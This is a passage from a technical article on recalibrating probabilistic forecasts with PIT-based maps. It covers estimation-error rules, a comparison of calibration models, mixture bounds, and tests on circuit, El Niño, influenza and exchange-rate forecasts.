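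The argument extends to k parameters. Near the best parameter values θ*, an estimate θ̂ loses ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ*), where the matrix I measures how sharply the expected log score falls away from its peak. If the family contains the true π, the maximum likelihood estimate has covariance I⁻¹/n in large samples, and the average loss is

k / (2n) nats per forecast.

For a family that does not contain π, *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) gives the expected divergence as the divergence of the family's best member from π plus Tr(I⁻¹J)/(2n), where J is the variance of the gradient of the log-likelihood for one observation. The second term equals k/(2n) when the family contains π.

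Recalibration therefore improves the expected score when D, the miscalibration that the family can remove, exceeds k/(2n), or equivalently when n exceeds k/(2D). The table applies this rule to forecasts with the right centre but too large a standard deviation. A 20-bin histogram has 19 free parameters because the shares must add up to 1.

| Stated standard deviation (true value 1) | Loss from miscalibration, in nats | Outcomes needed with 2 parameters | Outcomes needed with a 20-bin histogram |
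|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.0023 | 434 | 4,122 |
| 1.10 | 0.0085 | 118 | 1,114 |
| 1.20 | 0.0295 | 34 | 322 |
| 1.41 | 0.0966 | 11 | 99 |

At these sizes the forecaster only breaks even on average. With twice as many outcomes she keeps half of D, and with ten times as many she keeps nine tenths. The smallest numbers are rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation.

The table also leaves out approximation error, the miscalibration that remains even with the best member of the family. For a forecast 1.2 times too wide, the best beta density comes within 0.0001 nats of the exact correction. The best 20-bin histogram gains 0.0270 nats, compared with 0.0295 for the exact correction, which raises the histogram's break-even size from 322 to about 352.

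Correlated PITs increase the loss from estimation error. If they come in runs of ten identical values, J is ten times as large as I, so the loss is ten times as large and about 340 outcomes are needed instead of 34.

Results on short records roughly agree with the rule. Wu and Griffin recalibrated quarterly forecasts of US inflation with at most 150 past PITs. A spline (a curve built from joined pieces) with 13 parameters lowered the average log score by 0.045 nats, while a two-parameter beta density raised it by 0.032. By the formula, estimation error at n = 150 lowers the average score by 0.043 nats for 13 parameters and 0.007 for two. The spline's measured drop was not statistically significant, and a penalty in the fit should have reduced the estimation error somewhat, so the close match with the formula is partly luck.

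Rumack and colleagues found that a beta density improved the average score of influenza forecasts with roughly 150 PITs, and a more flexible method did so with roughly 300. They pooled PITs from 11 locations, so the number of independent outcomes was probably smaller than those counts.

### Choosing a calibration model

With a limited record, flexible recalibration models have more estimation error, but simple ones may miss the shape of the miscalibration. The models also differ near 0 and 1, where few PITs fall but the log score can change most.

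| Calibration model | Shapes it can represent | Behaviour near 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta density | hump, U or tilt | zero or infinite, unless a parameter is exactly 1 |
| Smoothed empirical distribution | any, with enough PITs | depends on the few most extreme PITs |
| Isotonic regression | any increasing map | no usable density without smoothing |
| Gaussian-process density | any smooth shape | finite and above zero |
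| Learned density estimator | corrections that differ between forecasts | depends on estimates of extreme quantiles |

**Beta density.** Gneiting and Ranjan proposed this correction for weighted averages of several forecasts, but it works for any density forecast. The calibration model is

h(u) = uᵃ⁻¹ (1 − u)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) makes the area equal 1, and a = b = 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. Maximum likelihood sets a and b so that the averages of log U and log(1 − U) under the model equal their averages in the record.

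A density of zero or infinity at the ends is sometimes right, though it can be a fault, as the previous section explained. When a forecast has the right centre and σ times the true standard deviation, its PIT density near 0 is roughly proportional to u raised to the power σ² − 1, with a mirror image near 1. The beta density has the same form, which is why it fits the 1.2 case so closely. When Wu and Griffin simulated forecasts that were too narrow, every beta correction passed a tail-sensitive test that every spline correction failed. They suggest that the spline's finite slope at the ends limits how much tail probability it can capture.

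A single beta density can't have two peaks. When Wu and Griffin simulated PITs with two or three peaks, no beta correction passed any of their four tests of uniformity. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) instead uses a weighted average of several beta densities, which can have multiple peaks. Each extra component adds three parameters, two for its shape and one for its weight.

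**Smoothed empirical distribution.** The empirical distribution at u is the share of past PITs at or below u. It is a step function, so it has no density. Rumack and colleagues smooth it with a cubic spline that never decreases, then differentiate the spline to get a density.

The smoothing has to span many PITs. If a forecaster just joined the steps with straight lines, h between two neighbouring PITs would be 1/n divided by the gap between them. These gaps are very uneven however long the record is, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would lose an average of 0.42 nats per forecast (1 minus Euler's constant). More data would not reduce this loss, because each new PIT adds another gap to estimate.

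A histogram smooths by pooling the PITs in each bin, but some bins may be empty. With 50 uniform PITs and 20 bins, one or two bins are empty on average. *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) notes that the raw empirical distribution has infinite expected KL divergence for this reason. The usual remedy is to add a small number γ to every count, so that a bin with m of the n PITs gets probability

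(m + γ) / (n + Bγ),

where B is the number of bins. With γ = 1, an empty bin in this example has h = 0.29, and an outcome there lowers the score by 1.25 nats instead of sending it to −∞. According to *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025), the lowest worst-case expected divergence that any estimator can achieve with B bins is (B − 1)/(2n) in large samples. Letting γ depend on the data achieves this, and γ = 1 comes within a factor of two.

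Kernel estimates, which Diebold, Hahn and Tay suggested, put a small bump on each PIT and average the bumps. Half of a bump centred at 0 lies below 0, where no PIT can fall, and the same problem occurs at 1. Without an adjustment, the estimated density at each end is about half as high as it should be.

**Isotonic regression.** Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon use isotonic regression to fit a curve to the share of past PITs at or below each PIT. These shares already increase with the PIT, so the curve passes through all of them and reproduces the empirical distribution. If the curve is flat between PITs, the recalibrated density there is zero. If straight lines join the points, the recalibrated forecast incurs the loss of 0.42 nats. Isotonic regression therefore suits users who need quantiles or intervals, but those who use the log score have to smooth the fitted curve first.

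**Gaussian-process density.** A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar heights. Graziani and colleagues use one to model log π, which keeps the estimated density above zero. They divide the PIT scale into bins and count the PITs in each. A bin with m PITs gives an estimate of the log density with variance about 1/m, and the process smooths these estimates across neighbouring bins. They use maximum likelihood to choose how far and how strongly to smooth, and h is the average density under the resulting posterior.

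This method can fit any smooth shape, including a central bump with raised ends. It can't use empty bins, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Graziani and colleagues aim for about 5 to 10 PITs per bin, so 20 bins need at least 100 to 200 PITs. h stays finite and positive at the ends, so it can only approximate a true density that goes to zero or infinity there.

**Learned density estimators.** *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) lets the correction depend on the forecast. A neural network takes several quantiles of the original forecast and a probability level, and returns the corrected quantile at that level. It is trained on separate data with a loss whose expected value is lowest at the true quantile. The density is then obtained by differentiating the corrected quantile function. At probability levels near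 0 and 1, the density depends on the slope between extreme quantiles, which can barely be estimated from a short record.

Such a network can correct forecasts that are too wide in winter and too narrow in summer, which a single map cannot do. But it has far more to learn, and Kuleshov and Deshpande's proofs assume that it estimates the conditional distribution well.

*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) tested recalibration on German electricity prices, refitting the correction each week to the previous 182 days. The original forecasts were already close to calibrated, with a CRPS of 2.65 euros per megawatt-hour (lower is better). Isotonic regression raised the CRPS to 2.67 and the learned estimator raised it to 2.78, even though both slightly reduced the overall calibration error. A higher CRPS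 would be expected when there is little miscalibration to remove and the correction still has to be estimated.

### How sure to be of the gain

A posterior distribution over π also shows how uncertain the predicted gain is. Graziani and colleagues divide the predicted gain, ∫ h log h, by its posterior standard deviation and call the ratio the forecast advantage measure. A value of 2 means the predicted gain is two standard deviations above zero. As the record grows, the predicted gain approaches a constant and its standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n, so the measure grows as √n.

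In large samples, if h is close to π, the measure is approximately √n times the mean of log h(U) divided by its root mean square. For a forecast 1.2 times too wide, the measure is only 0.8 after 34 outcomes, the break-even size for two parameters, and reaches 2 after about 218. A forecaster who recalibrates at the break-even size therefore has an expected gain of about zero, and she needs several times as many outcomes to be reasonably confident of an improvement.

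The measure depends on the same assumptions as the fit, so an overconfident model can give a high value without any real gain.

The fit-quality measure from the previous section, the posterior average of KL(π‖h), gives another check. In the model of Graziani and colleagues, it is half the posterior variance of log π, averaged over h. In a large sample, a bin with m of the N PITs has variance 1/m and weight m/N, so each bin contributes 1/(2N) and all B bins together contribute

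B / (2N).

The appendix derives B/(2N) using natural logarithms, so the result is in nats. The main text quotes it beside a formula in bits, where it should be B/(2N log 2), or about 0.72 B/N. With 20 bins and 400 PITs, it is 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits. The k/(2n) rule gives almost the same value, (B − 1)/(2N). The appendix has B instead of B − 1 because its model also estimates the total count.

To use the check, a modeller fits h to records of increasing length and sees whether the expected divergence falls in proportion to 1/N. If the divergence levels off, the model may have a flaw, such as the wrong kind of smoothing, that random variation obscured in the shorter records.

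Both the forecast advantage measure and this check assume that the PITs are independent. When successive PITs are correlated, the fit may be distorted, especially in a short record, and the predicted gain and its uncertainty become unreliable. Graziani and colleagues therefore thin the record, keeping one PIT in every few. They choose the spacing from the autocorrelation function, which shows how quickly the correlation between PITs falls as the time between them grows.

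Thinning discards useful information when PITs are only partly correlated, though it loses nothing from a record of identical runs. Graziani and colleagues used an El Niño record of 394 monthly forecasts, with PITs correlated over more than 15 months. Keeping one in 15 would have left only 26, so they kept one in five as a compromise. Recalibration may still improve the score without thinning, but they stress that the size of the gain is then harder to predict.

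### Protection against a bad fit

To penalize large corrections, Wu and Griffin set up the parameters θ of their static maps so that θ = 0 means no correction, then maximize

average of log h(U) − 0.01 ‖θ‖².

With few PITs, many corrections fit almost equally well, and the penalty favours the smallest. Because the penalty applies to the average rather than the total, its influence does not fade as the record grows, so it acts like shrinkage with a fixed λ. If a fixed penalty were subtracted from the total instead, the data would eventually outweigh it.

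Rumack and colleagues use a mixture of a beta density, a smoothed empirical distribution and a null member, which leaves the forecast unchanged. To weight them for one influenza season, they set that season aside, recalibrate each remaining season using only the other remaining seasons, and choose the weights that maximize the log score of the recalibrated forecasts. This scores each correction on data it was not fitted to, so an overfitted one tends to lose weight to the null member. The weights are still estimates, though, and can be wrong for the season that was set aside.

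A Bayesian mixture offers a firmer guarantee. Let member 0 be the original forecast, with prior weight w, and let one or more recalibrated forecasts share the remaining weight. Write Pⱼ(n) for the product of member j's densities at the first n observed values, and let

S(n) = w P₀(n) + w₁ P₁(n) + w₂ P₂(n) + …,

with S(0) = 1. Before each outcome, Bayes' rule weights every member in proportion to its prior weight times its product so far. The mixture's density at the nth observed value is therefore S(n)/S(n − 1). When these ratios are multiplied over the whole record, everything cancels except S(n). Since no term in the sum is negative,

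S(n) ≥ w P₀(n).

Taking logarithms gives

total log score of the mixture ≥ total log score of the original − log(1/w).

The mixture's total score can never be more than log(1/w) nats worse than the original forecast's, however long the record. With w = ½ the limit is 0.69 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per forecast over 1,000 forecasts. The proof does not require independent PITs, stable miscalibration or a correct model. The corrections in the recalibrated members can be refitted after every outcome, as long as each refit uses only past data.

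A bettor in Kelly's horse race could get the same protection with separate accounts. He puts a share w of his money in an account that follows the original forecast, and never moves money between accounts. He then always has at least w times what he would have had by following the original forecast alone.

The same argument applies to every member, so a correction with prior weight 0.1 can outscore the mixture by at most log 10, or 2.30 nats, in total. If that correction perfectly fixes a forecast 1.2 times too wide, it takes about 78 forecasts on average to gain 2.30 nats over the original. A larger prior weight on the original forecast protects better against a bad correction but delays the benefit of a good one.

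The bound depends on updating the weights by Bayes' rule. If the null member has a fixed weight w, as in Rumack and colleagues' method within a season, the mixture can lose up to log(1/w) nats on each forecast, and these losses can add up. Wu and Griffin do update their weights, and one of their members never changes the forecast. But after each update they raise the weights to the power 0.95 and add a small constant. This makes recent performance count for more, so the mixture can respond sooner when the miscalibration changes. However, the ratios no longer cancel, so the bound on the total loss is no longer guaranteed.

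## Tests on circuit, climate and influenza forecasts

The expected gain from recalibration depends on future forecasts having the same errors as past ones. Graziani and colleagues tested recalibration on forecasts of an electronic circuit's voltage and of Pacific sea temperatures, and Rumack and colleagues tested it on influenza forecasts. In all three tests, the researchers fitted the correction to one part of the record and scored it on another.

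### A chaotic circuit

The circuit's voltages imitate the Moore–Spiegel equations, a simplified model of a parcel of fluid that rises and falls in a layered fluid while exchanging heat with it. At the chosen settings the circuit is chaotic, so small differences in its starting state grow quickly. The equations predict the circuit poorly, so Graziani and colleagues used an empirical model instead.

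From 14 hours of measurements they took 2,048 uncorrelated starting states. They ran the model from 127 slightly different versions of each state to predict one voltage 0.8 milliseconds ahead. To turn the 127 predictions into a density, they placed a normal curve on each one and blended the result with the voltage's long-run distribution. They chose the width of the curves and the blending weight to minimize average ignorance, but the forecasts were still clearly too wide. Both steps add spread, so neither can correct predictions that are already too spread out.

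They repeated the test with seven training sets, from 200 to 1,600 forecasts, each time testing on the rest. With 566 training forecasts, recalibration gained about 0.6 bits (0.42 nats) per forecast over the remaining 1,482 rounds of the entropy game. A normal forecast with the right centre but 2.3 times the true standard deviation would lose about as much. The gain is far too large to be due to chance. Even if single results had a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average over 1,482 uncorrelated rounds would have a standard error of only 0.026 bits.

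The individual results formed a sharp peak at the highest possible gain and a long tail of losses. Both follow from the shape of the fitted PIT density h, because each result is log₂ h(U). The density had a hump in the middle and fell to about 0.2 at the ends, so an outcome near either end lost up to about 2.3 bits (−log₂ 0.2), nearly four times the average gain. These losses were rare because few outcomes fell near the ends. If the true density is 0.2 over the outermost tenth of the PIT scale, only 2% of outcomes land there.

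Results cluster at the maximum because the density h is nearly flat near its peak. Around the peak u₀, log₂ h(u) is approximately w₀ − c(u − u₀)², where w₀ is the largest possible gain. A result lies within ε of w₀ whenever U is within √(ε/c) of u₀, so halving ε reduces the share of such results by only about 29%.

The gains predicted from the training data matched the actual gains well, although the actual gains were slightly higher with the largest training sets. Graziani and colleagues suspect that their smoothing method was not quite suitable, since the fit-quality measure also stopped improving at those sizes. Too much smoothing would have this effect because it makes the correction too weak. Under the small-error approximation, a correction at 90% of the right strength produces an actual gain 22% higher than the predicted gain. But the largest training set left only 448 forecasts for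 testing, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The circuit provided nearly ideal conditions for recalibration. The record was long, the starting states were uncorrelated, and the settings stayed fixed, so the miscalibration was unlikely to change.

### El Niño temperatures

The second test used the NINO 3.4 index, the monthly mean sea surface temperature in a region of the equatorial Pacific. The forecasts came from the North American Multimodel Ensemble, a collection of climate models with hindcasts (forecasts made afterwards for past dates). Graziani and colleagues used only the five of its 15 models that ran every month with a constant number of simulations. If the set of models had changed partway through, past errors would have been a poor guide to later ones.

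They had 430 monthly hindcasts from 1982 to 2017, each extending 1 to 11 months ahead. They used the first 36 to correct each model's bias and to set the weights and widths of the normal curves that turned the simulations into densities. The remaining 394 forecasts still predicted temperatures that were too high, and their PITs were correlated across more than 15 months. They tested on all the forecasts from the last 74 months and trained on every fifth forecast before that, which gave 64 training forecasts spread over about 27 years.

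Average gains ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 bits, and the advantage was clearest at lead times of about four months or more. At eight months, the fitted PIT density ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5, so results for individual forecasts ranged from a loss of 1 bit to a gain of 0.6 bits. The forecast advantage measure (the predicted gain divided by its uncertainty) was between 1 and 2 at all but the shortest lead time. Graziani and colleagues describe values in this range as moderate confidence.

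These 74 test cases contain much less information than 74 independent ones. If the correlation between monthly gains halves every five months, the average of 74 gains is about as uncertain as the average of six independent ones. If single gains also have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the standard error of the average is about 0.21 bits. An average gain of 0.2 bits could then easily arise by chance, while one of 0.6 bits would be nearly three standard errors above zero. The 11 lead times are not separate tests either, because they all use nearly the same six years of temperatures.

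The comparison also gave recalibration an advantage, because the original forecasts used corrections fitted to 36 months of records, while the recalibrated forecasts used a further 320 months. Refitting the original bias correction to the longer record might have produced some of the same gain.

The Pacific warmed during the training period, so the test years had a somewhat different climate, but a correction learned from the earlier decades still helped the forecasts. Graziani and colleagues suggest that a forecasting system's miscalibration may change more slowly than the climate it predicts.

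### Twenty-seven influenza forecasters

Rumack and colleagues recalibrated 27 forecasters from the FluSight Network, a group of teams in the CDC contest. The forecasters included mechanistic models of transmission, statistical models and simple baselines. Each had used a single method to forecast all nine seasons from 2010–11 to 2018–19. The forecasts covered the United States as a whole and ten regions, for 29 weeks of each season.

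All seven targets were based on the percentage of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness. The four short-term targets were this percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The three seasonal targets were the week the flu season begins, the peak week and the peak percentage.

They tested each season with a correction fitted to the other eight. They used only PITs from within three weeks of the same calendar week, because a forecaster's errors change during an epidemic. Some forecasters predict too little change from week to week, so their PITs are too high while cases are rising and too low while cases are falling. Pooling the whole season would let these errors cancel. With seven weeks, 11 locations and eight seasons, each correction used up to 616 PITs. Narrower windows gave the flexible correction too few PITs, and much wider ones made the beta correction slightly worse.

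On the short-term targets, recalibration improved the average log score of "almost all" forecasters according to the paper's text, and of all of them according to a figure caption. The average improvement was about as large as the gain from shortening the forecast horizon by one week. On the seasonal targets, only about three quarters of forecasters improved, although the average score across all 27 still rose.

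For each forecaster and short-term target, Rumack and colleagues plotted the gain in log score against the increase in the entropy of the PITs. The points followed a line with a slope of about 1. The gain formula predicts this slope for a single map, because the gain equals the drop in the PITs' divergence from uniform. In this test the map varied with the calendar week, so the match did not have to be exact. The slope confirms the theory, but a harmful correction would lie on the same line, below zero, so the evidence that recalibration helps is that the gains were positive.

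After recalibration, PIT entropy was close to zero for 25 of the 27 forecasters. The other two were very similar to each other, and both scored worse than a forecaster who spread the probability evenly over all outcomes.

This evidence is weaker than the large number of forecasts suggests. All 27 forecasters predicted the same nine seasons, and flu levels in different regions tend to rise and fall together. Leaving out one season also allows the correction to be fitted to data from later seasons, which a forecaster working in real time would not have.

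### Why seasonal targets were harder

The seasonal results were weaker because the late-season PITs near one half make earlier forecasts too confident. These PITs arise because the forecasts use bins. Once the peak has clearly passed, the cumulative probability jumps from about 0 to about 1 within the correct week's bin and is one half at the bin's midpoint.

Suppose the early forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but one fifth of the training PITs come from seasons whose peak had already passed, and all of these equal one half. The central fifth of the PIT scale then contains 36% of the PITs, so h is 1.8 there and 0.8 elsewhere. Applied to the early forecasts, this correction loses

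0.2 log 1.8 + 0.8 log 0.8 = −0.061 nats

per forecast on average. The late forecasts gain almost nothing in return, because a probability that is already close to 1 can hardly rise.

Matching calendar weeks does not fully separate the two groups. The peak comes at different times in different seasons, and forecasters often can't tell that it has passed until several weeks later.

Part of the problem is how the PIT is defined for binned forecasts. When the cumulative distribution jumps at the outcome, Gneiting and Ranjan draw the PIT at random between the values just before and just after the jump. A forecast that puts all its probability on the correct bin then has a uniform PIT, as a perfect forecast should. This definition would remove the harmful correction in the example above. However, random PITs from late forecasts would still dilute evidence of real miscalibration earlier in the season,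 so forecasts from before and after the peak would need separate corrections.

### Why averaged forecasts are too wide

Forecasters often combine several densities into a weighted average, as the FluSight Network did with its 27 forecasts. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, give the variance of the result. If forecast i has weight wᵢ, mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and m is the weighted average of the means, the combined variance is

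Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The second term, D, measures how much the forecasters disagree. Disagreement widens the combined forecast, but it also makes the averaged mean more accurate relative to the individual means. For any outcome y,

(y − m)² = Σ wᵢ(y − mᵢ)² − D.

If each forecaster's stated variance matches her average squared error, the average squared error of m is the average of Σ wᵢvᵢ − D. The combined forecast's variance is Σ wᵢvᵢ + D, which is too large by twice the disagreement D, on average.

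For example, let Y = A + B + noise, with all three terms independent and N(0, 1). One forecaster sees A and issues N(A, 2), while the other sees B and issues N(B, 2). Each forecast is ideal given what its forecaster knows. If the two are combined with equal weights, the disagreement between their means adds 0.5 to the variance on average. The combined forecast therefore has an average variance of 2.5, but its mean has an average squared error of only 1.5. Someone who knew both A and B would issue N(A + B, 1).

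Gneiting and Ranjan prove a more general result using PITs. The combined cumulative distribution is the weighted average of the individual ones, so its PIT is the weighted average of their PITs. A uniform PIT has variance 1/12, or 0.083. The average of two uniform PITs with correlation ρ has variance (1 + ρ)/24, which is lower unless the PITs are identical. In the example, the variance is 0.062. The combined PITs therefore cluster towards the middle, so their histogram has a hump even though both original histograms are flat.

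The extra width can help when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Shandross and colleagues combined forecasts of flu hospital admissions from the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, which were unusual after the pandemic. The 95% intervals of the averaged densities contained 96.0% of outcomes. No individual model that forecast regularly had intervals that contained more than 92%, and several were below 75%. The averaged forecasts were still somewhat too wide in the middle, since their 50% intervals contained 57.4% of outcomes.

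### Average first, then recalibrate

Rumack and colleagues tried combining the FluSight Network's forecasts before recalibrating them, and also the reverse. Both orders improved on the original combination, but averaging first and then recalibrating worked best. The improvement was about as large as the gain from shortening the forecast horizon by two days.

The theory above explains why the order of recalibration and averaging matters. Averaging recalibrated forecasts makes the result too wide, and no later step corrects it. In the example with A and B, recalibrating first would change nothing because both forecasts are already calibrated. Recalibrating after averaging removes the hump that averaging creates.

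Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza*, ran a stricter test on the same 27 forecasters. For each of the three seasons from 2016–17 to 2018–19, they trained only on earlier seasons, as a real-time forecaster would have to. They fitted the weights and a beta correction together and included only the short-term targets.

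| Method | Average log score on test seasons |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | −3.06 |
| Weighted average with a beta correction | −3.03 |
| Mixture of two beta corrections, each with its own weights | −3.02 |

The gains of 0.03 and 0.04 nats are small, and they only approximate gains in the log score, though closely, because the scoring used the contest's cutoff at −10. The corrections removed the excess width, but the corrected forecasts were too low in the test seasons, especially at longer horizons. The 2017–18 season was one of the most severe in recent years. Wattanachit and colleagues note that overly wide forecasts are more likely to cover such a season, so a user who mainly fears missing a large outbreak might still prefer them.

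More recent data show how much calibration can vary between seasons. Teams in the CDC contest now submit quantiles of weekly hospital admissions, and the official forecast uses the median of the teams' quantiles. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the official forecast's national intervals contained the outcome.

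| Season | Weeks evaluated | Outcomes in 50% intervals | Outcomes in 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 14 | 57.7% | 80.8% |
| 2023–24 | 23 | 44.2% | 90.7% |
| 2024–25 | 21 | 70.2% | 91.7% |

The central half of the forecast was too wide in the first season, too narrow in the second and much too wide in the third. If a forecaster had corrected only the probability of the central half, using the share of outcomes that fell there the previous season, she would have lost 0.030 nats per forecast in 2023–24 and 0.054 in 2024–25, by the two-cell formula. Some of this variation is chance, because the seasons have so few weeks and the forecasts overlap. But the teams also change their models from year to year, which is why Frutos and colleagues did not use one season's performance to set the weights for the next.

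## Miscalibration that changes over time

The official influenza forecasts in the previous section were too wide in the middle in one season and too narrow in the next, so the correction from the first season made the second season's forecasts worse. Any map fitted to the whole past has a similar problem. If π_t is the PIT density in period t, the best fixed map is the average of all the π_t, which may not match π_t in any single period. In the two-state example, where forecasts were too wide in winter and too narrow in summer, the best fixed map left every forecast unchanged.

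### Separate maps and late maps

A forecaster who can tell the periods apart in advance can fit a separate map to each group. This adds the mutual information between the PIT and the group to her expected gain, but it leaves fewer PITs for each map. If she divides n outcomes among m groups and fits k parameters in each, a group with nⱼ outcomes loses k/(2nⱼ) on a share nⱼ/n of the forecasts. The total estimation loss is then mk/(2n) per forecast instead of k/(2n), so the split pays only if the mutual information exceeds

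(m − 1)k / (2n).

Suppose her stated standard deviation is 10% too large in half of the periods and 10% too small in the other half. Correcting each half separately gains about 0.010 nats per forecast, while a single map gains almost nothing. If each map has two parameters, using two maps instead of one starts to improve her score after about 100 outcomes. If she used twelve monthly maps to recover the same 0.010 nats, she would need about 1,100 outcomes.

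The calendar-matched training that Rumack and colleagues used for influenza is a split of this kind, with overlapping groups. They point out that it can improve resolution as well as reliability, because identical forecasts from different weeks receive different corrections, which add calendar information that the original forecasts lacked. For diseases without a season, they suggest grouping forecasts by whether cases are rising or falling, or training only on recent forecasts if the errors change slowly. If the forecasting model has changed, they suggest running the current version on past data to get a usable record.

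A map trained on recent forecasts adjusts to a change only after it has happened. In the two-state example, using the current state's map gains 0.131 nats per forecast, while using the other state's map loses 0.418. If a forecaster needs d periods to notice each switch, recalibration improves her total score only when the states last more than 4.2d periods. With a delay of ten periods, they must last at least 42.

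### How the adaptive maps work

Wu and Griffin both follow recent PITs and try to predict the error. They correct weighted averages of several models' densities. The weights depend on the models' past performance, so they change over time, which changes the shape of the combined density and can change its miscalibration.

Their map is a beta density or a spline, with parameters θ. After each outcome they move θ along the gradient of log h(U), the direction that would have raised the latest score fastest. For the beta density, the derivative with respect to a is log u minus the average of log U under the current model. The derivative with respect to b is the same with 1 − u in place of u. With no correction, both averages are −1. For a PIT of 0.5, both logarithms are −0.69, which is above −1, so a and b rise together and the density develops a slight hump. A PIT of 0.99 raises a and lowers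 b, which tilts the density towards high PITs.

One PIT provides little information about π_t, so the size of the step matters. Wu and Griffin divide each gradient by a running measure of how large recent gradients have been. They then run five updating rules, or filters, side by side. Each filter adds a slow component, which accumulates every step, to a fast one, which decays towards zero and so follows temporary errors. One filter never changes, while in the most responsive one the fast component loses 40% of its value each period. The final map is a weighted average of the five, giving more weight to filters that have scored well recently. The influence of a past score halves about every 14 periods.

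Their second method adds a small neural network. Averaged densities tend to be too wide when the component models disagree, as the previous section explained, and a forecaster can see the disagreement before the outcome. The network takes eight features of the current density, including its median, the widths of its central 50% and 90%, its skewness and the lengths of its tails. Each feature enters as a rank among its own past values. From these the network sets a first map, h₁, and the filters supply a second, h₂, which corrects whatever the first has missed. The gains add up:

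log h₁(U) + log h₂(H₁(U)).

The network has one hidden layer of four to six units. Wu and Griffin refit it at regular intervals on past data and use the latest quarter of those data to decide when to stop training.

### Seven simulated scenarios

In each scenario, 20 simulated forecasters predict about 2,000 outcomes, and Wu and Griffin repeat the exercise ten times. The static maps use all past PITs and are up to 50 periods old. The table gives the average gain over the uncorrected forecast, in nats per period.

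| Error in the combined forecast | Static spline | Spline filters | Spline filters and network | Static beta | Beta filters | Beta filters and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 0.013 | −0.005 | −0.009 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Biased | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Two peaks | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.001 | −0.010 | 0.002 |
| Three peaks | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.116 | 0.002 | −0.010 | 0.007 |
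| Too wide, scheduled jumps in level | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.128 |
| Too wide, random jumps in level | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.120 |
| Alternating spread | 0.040 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.025 | 0.116 | 0.143 |

In the first two rows the miscalibration is constant, and the static map beat both adaptive methods by 0.015 to 0.022 nats. The static map becomes more precise as the record grows, while an adaptive map keeps changing with chance variation in the latest PITs. By the k/(2n) rule, the beta filters lost about as much as would a beta density fitted to only the latest 50 or so PITs. In the too-narrow scenario there was little to gain, and the adaptive splines scored worse than the uncorrected forecast. By the condition for improvement, this means they were further from the true PIT density than the uniform density was.

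Alternating spread gave the opposite result. The forecasters nearly agreed for spells averaging 200 periods and then scattered widely for spells averaging 100. The filters beat the static map in all ten replications, by 0.072 nats for the spline and 0.091 for the beta. Wu and Griffin attribute this to the two regimes distorting the PITs in opposite ways, which leaves a static map almost no correction to learn. The distortions cancelled only partly, though, since the static maps still gained 0.040 and 0.025 nats and the uncorrected forecast failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of uniformity in every replication. The long spells also helped the filters, because a correction remained useful for some time after they had learned it.

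The two scenarios with jumps in level show that filters do not always beat a static map when the error changes over time. The forecasters cannot observe the jumps, and the combination reweights the forecasters after each one. Most of the resulting miscalibration is a persistent excess width, which a static map removes. The rest drifts as the weights adjust, but the filters tracked this drift too late and scored 0.014 to 0.018 nats worse than the static map. The network responded to the changing shape of the forecast and scored 0.035 to 0.059 nats better than the static map.

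The network's advantage was clearest when the combination changed its weights quickly. In that case, under alternating spread, the gains of the static maps and the filters fell to around zero, while the network's own map still gained about 0.065 nats with the spline and 0.045 with the beta. Wu and Griffin also averaged the gains around every switch. The network's average gain jumped to about 0.2 nats as soon as the forecasters began to scatter, while those of the other methods stayed near zero for at least 30 periods.

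Beta maps barely helped when the PIT density π had two or three peaks. The best beta density is hardly closer to such a π than the uniform density is, so a static beta map gained 0.001 and 0.002 nats, while a static spline gained 0.048 and 0.080. Updating the beta map more often only added noise, and the beta filters lost 0.010 nats in both scenarios.

Adaptive maps can also make successive PITs depend on one another. Suppose the original PITs are uniform and independent. After a high PIT, the filter tilts h towards high values, which lowers H(u) for every u between 0 and 1, so the next recalibrated PIT tends to be low. Wu and Griffin checked for this dependence at 12 settings of the combination method, using the Ljung–Box test for correlation between PITs up to four periods apart. In the scenario with random jumps, the uncorrected forecasts passed at 7.1 of the 12 settings on average, while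 those recalibrated with adaptive beta maps passed at none. Adaptive splines reduced the number of passes by less, and static maps left it almost unchanged. When the PITs are dependent, past PITs still help to predict the next one, so some of the loss remains recoverable.

### Exchange rates and inflation

In their first application, Wu and Griffin recalibrate forecasts from a combination of 32 models, using monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2020. The forecasts were already close to calibrated, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject uniformity for any currency. No method improved the log score significantly at the 5% level, and some made it significantly worse. The static spline, for example, lost about 0.04 nats a month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. Losses of this size are unsurprising when there is almost nothing to correct,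 because a 13-parameter spline fitted to 200 PITs would lose about 0.033 nats from estimation error alone. Most methods improved the score for the yen, whose forecasts were the most miscalibrated, but not significantly.

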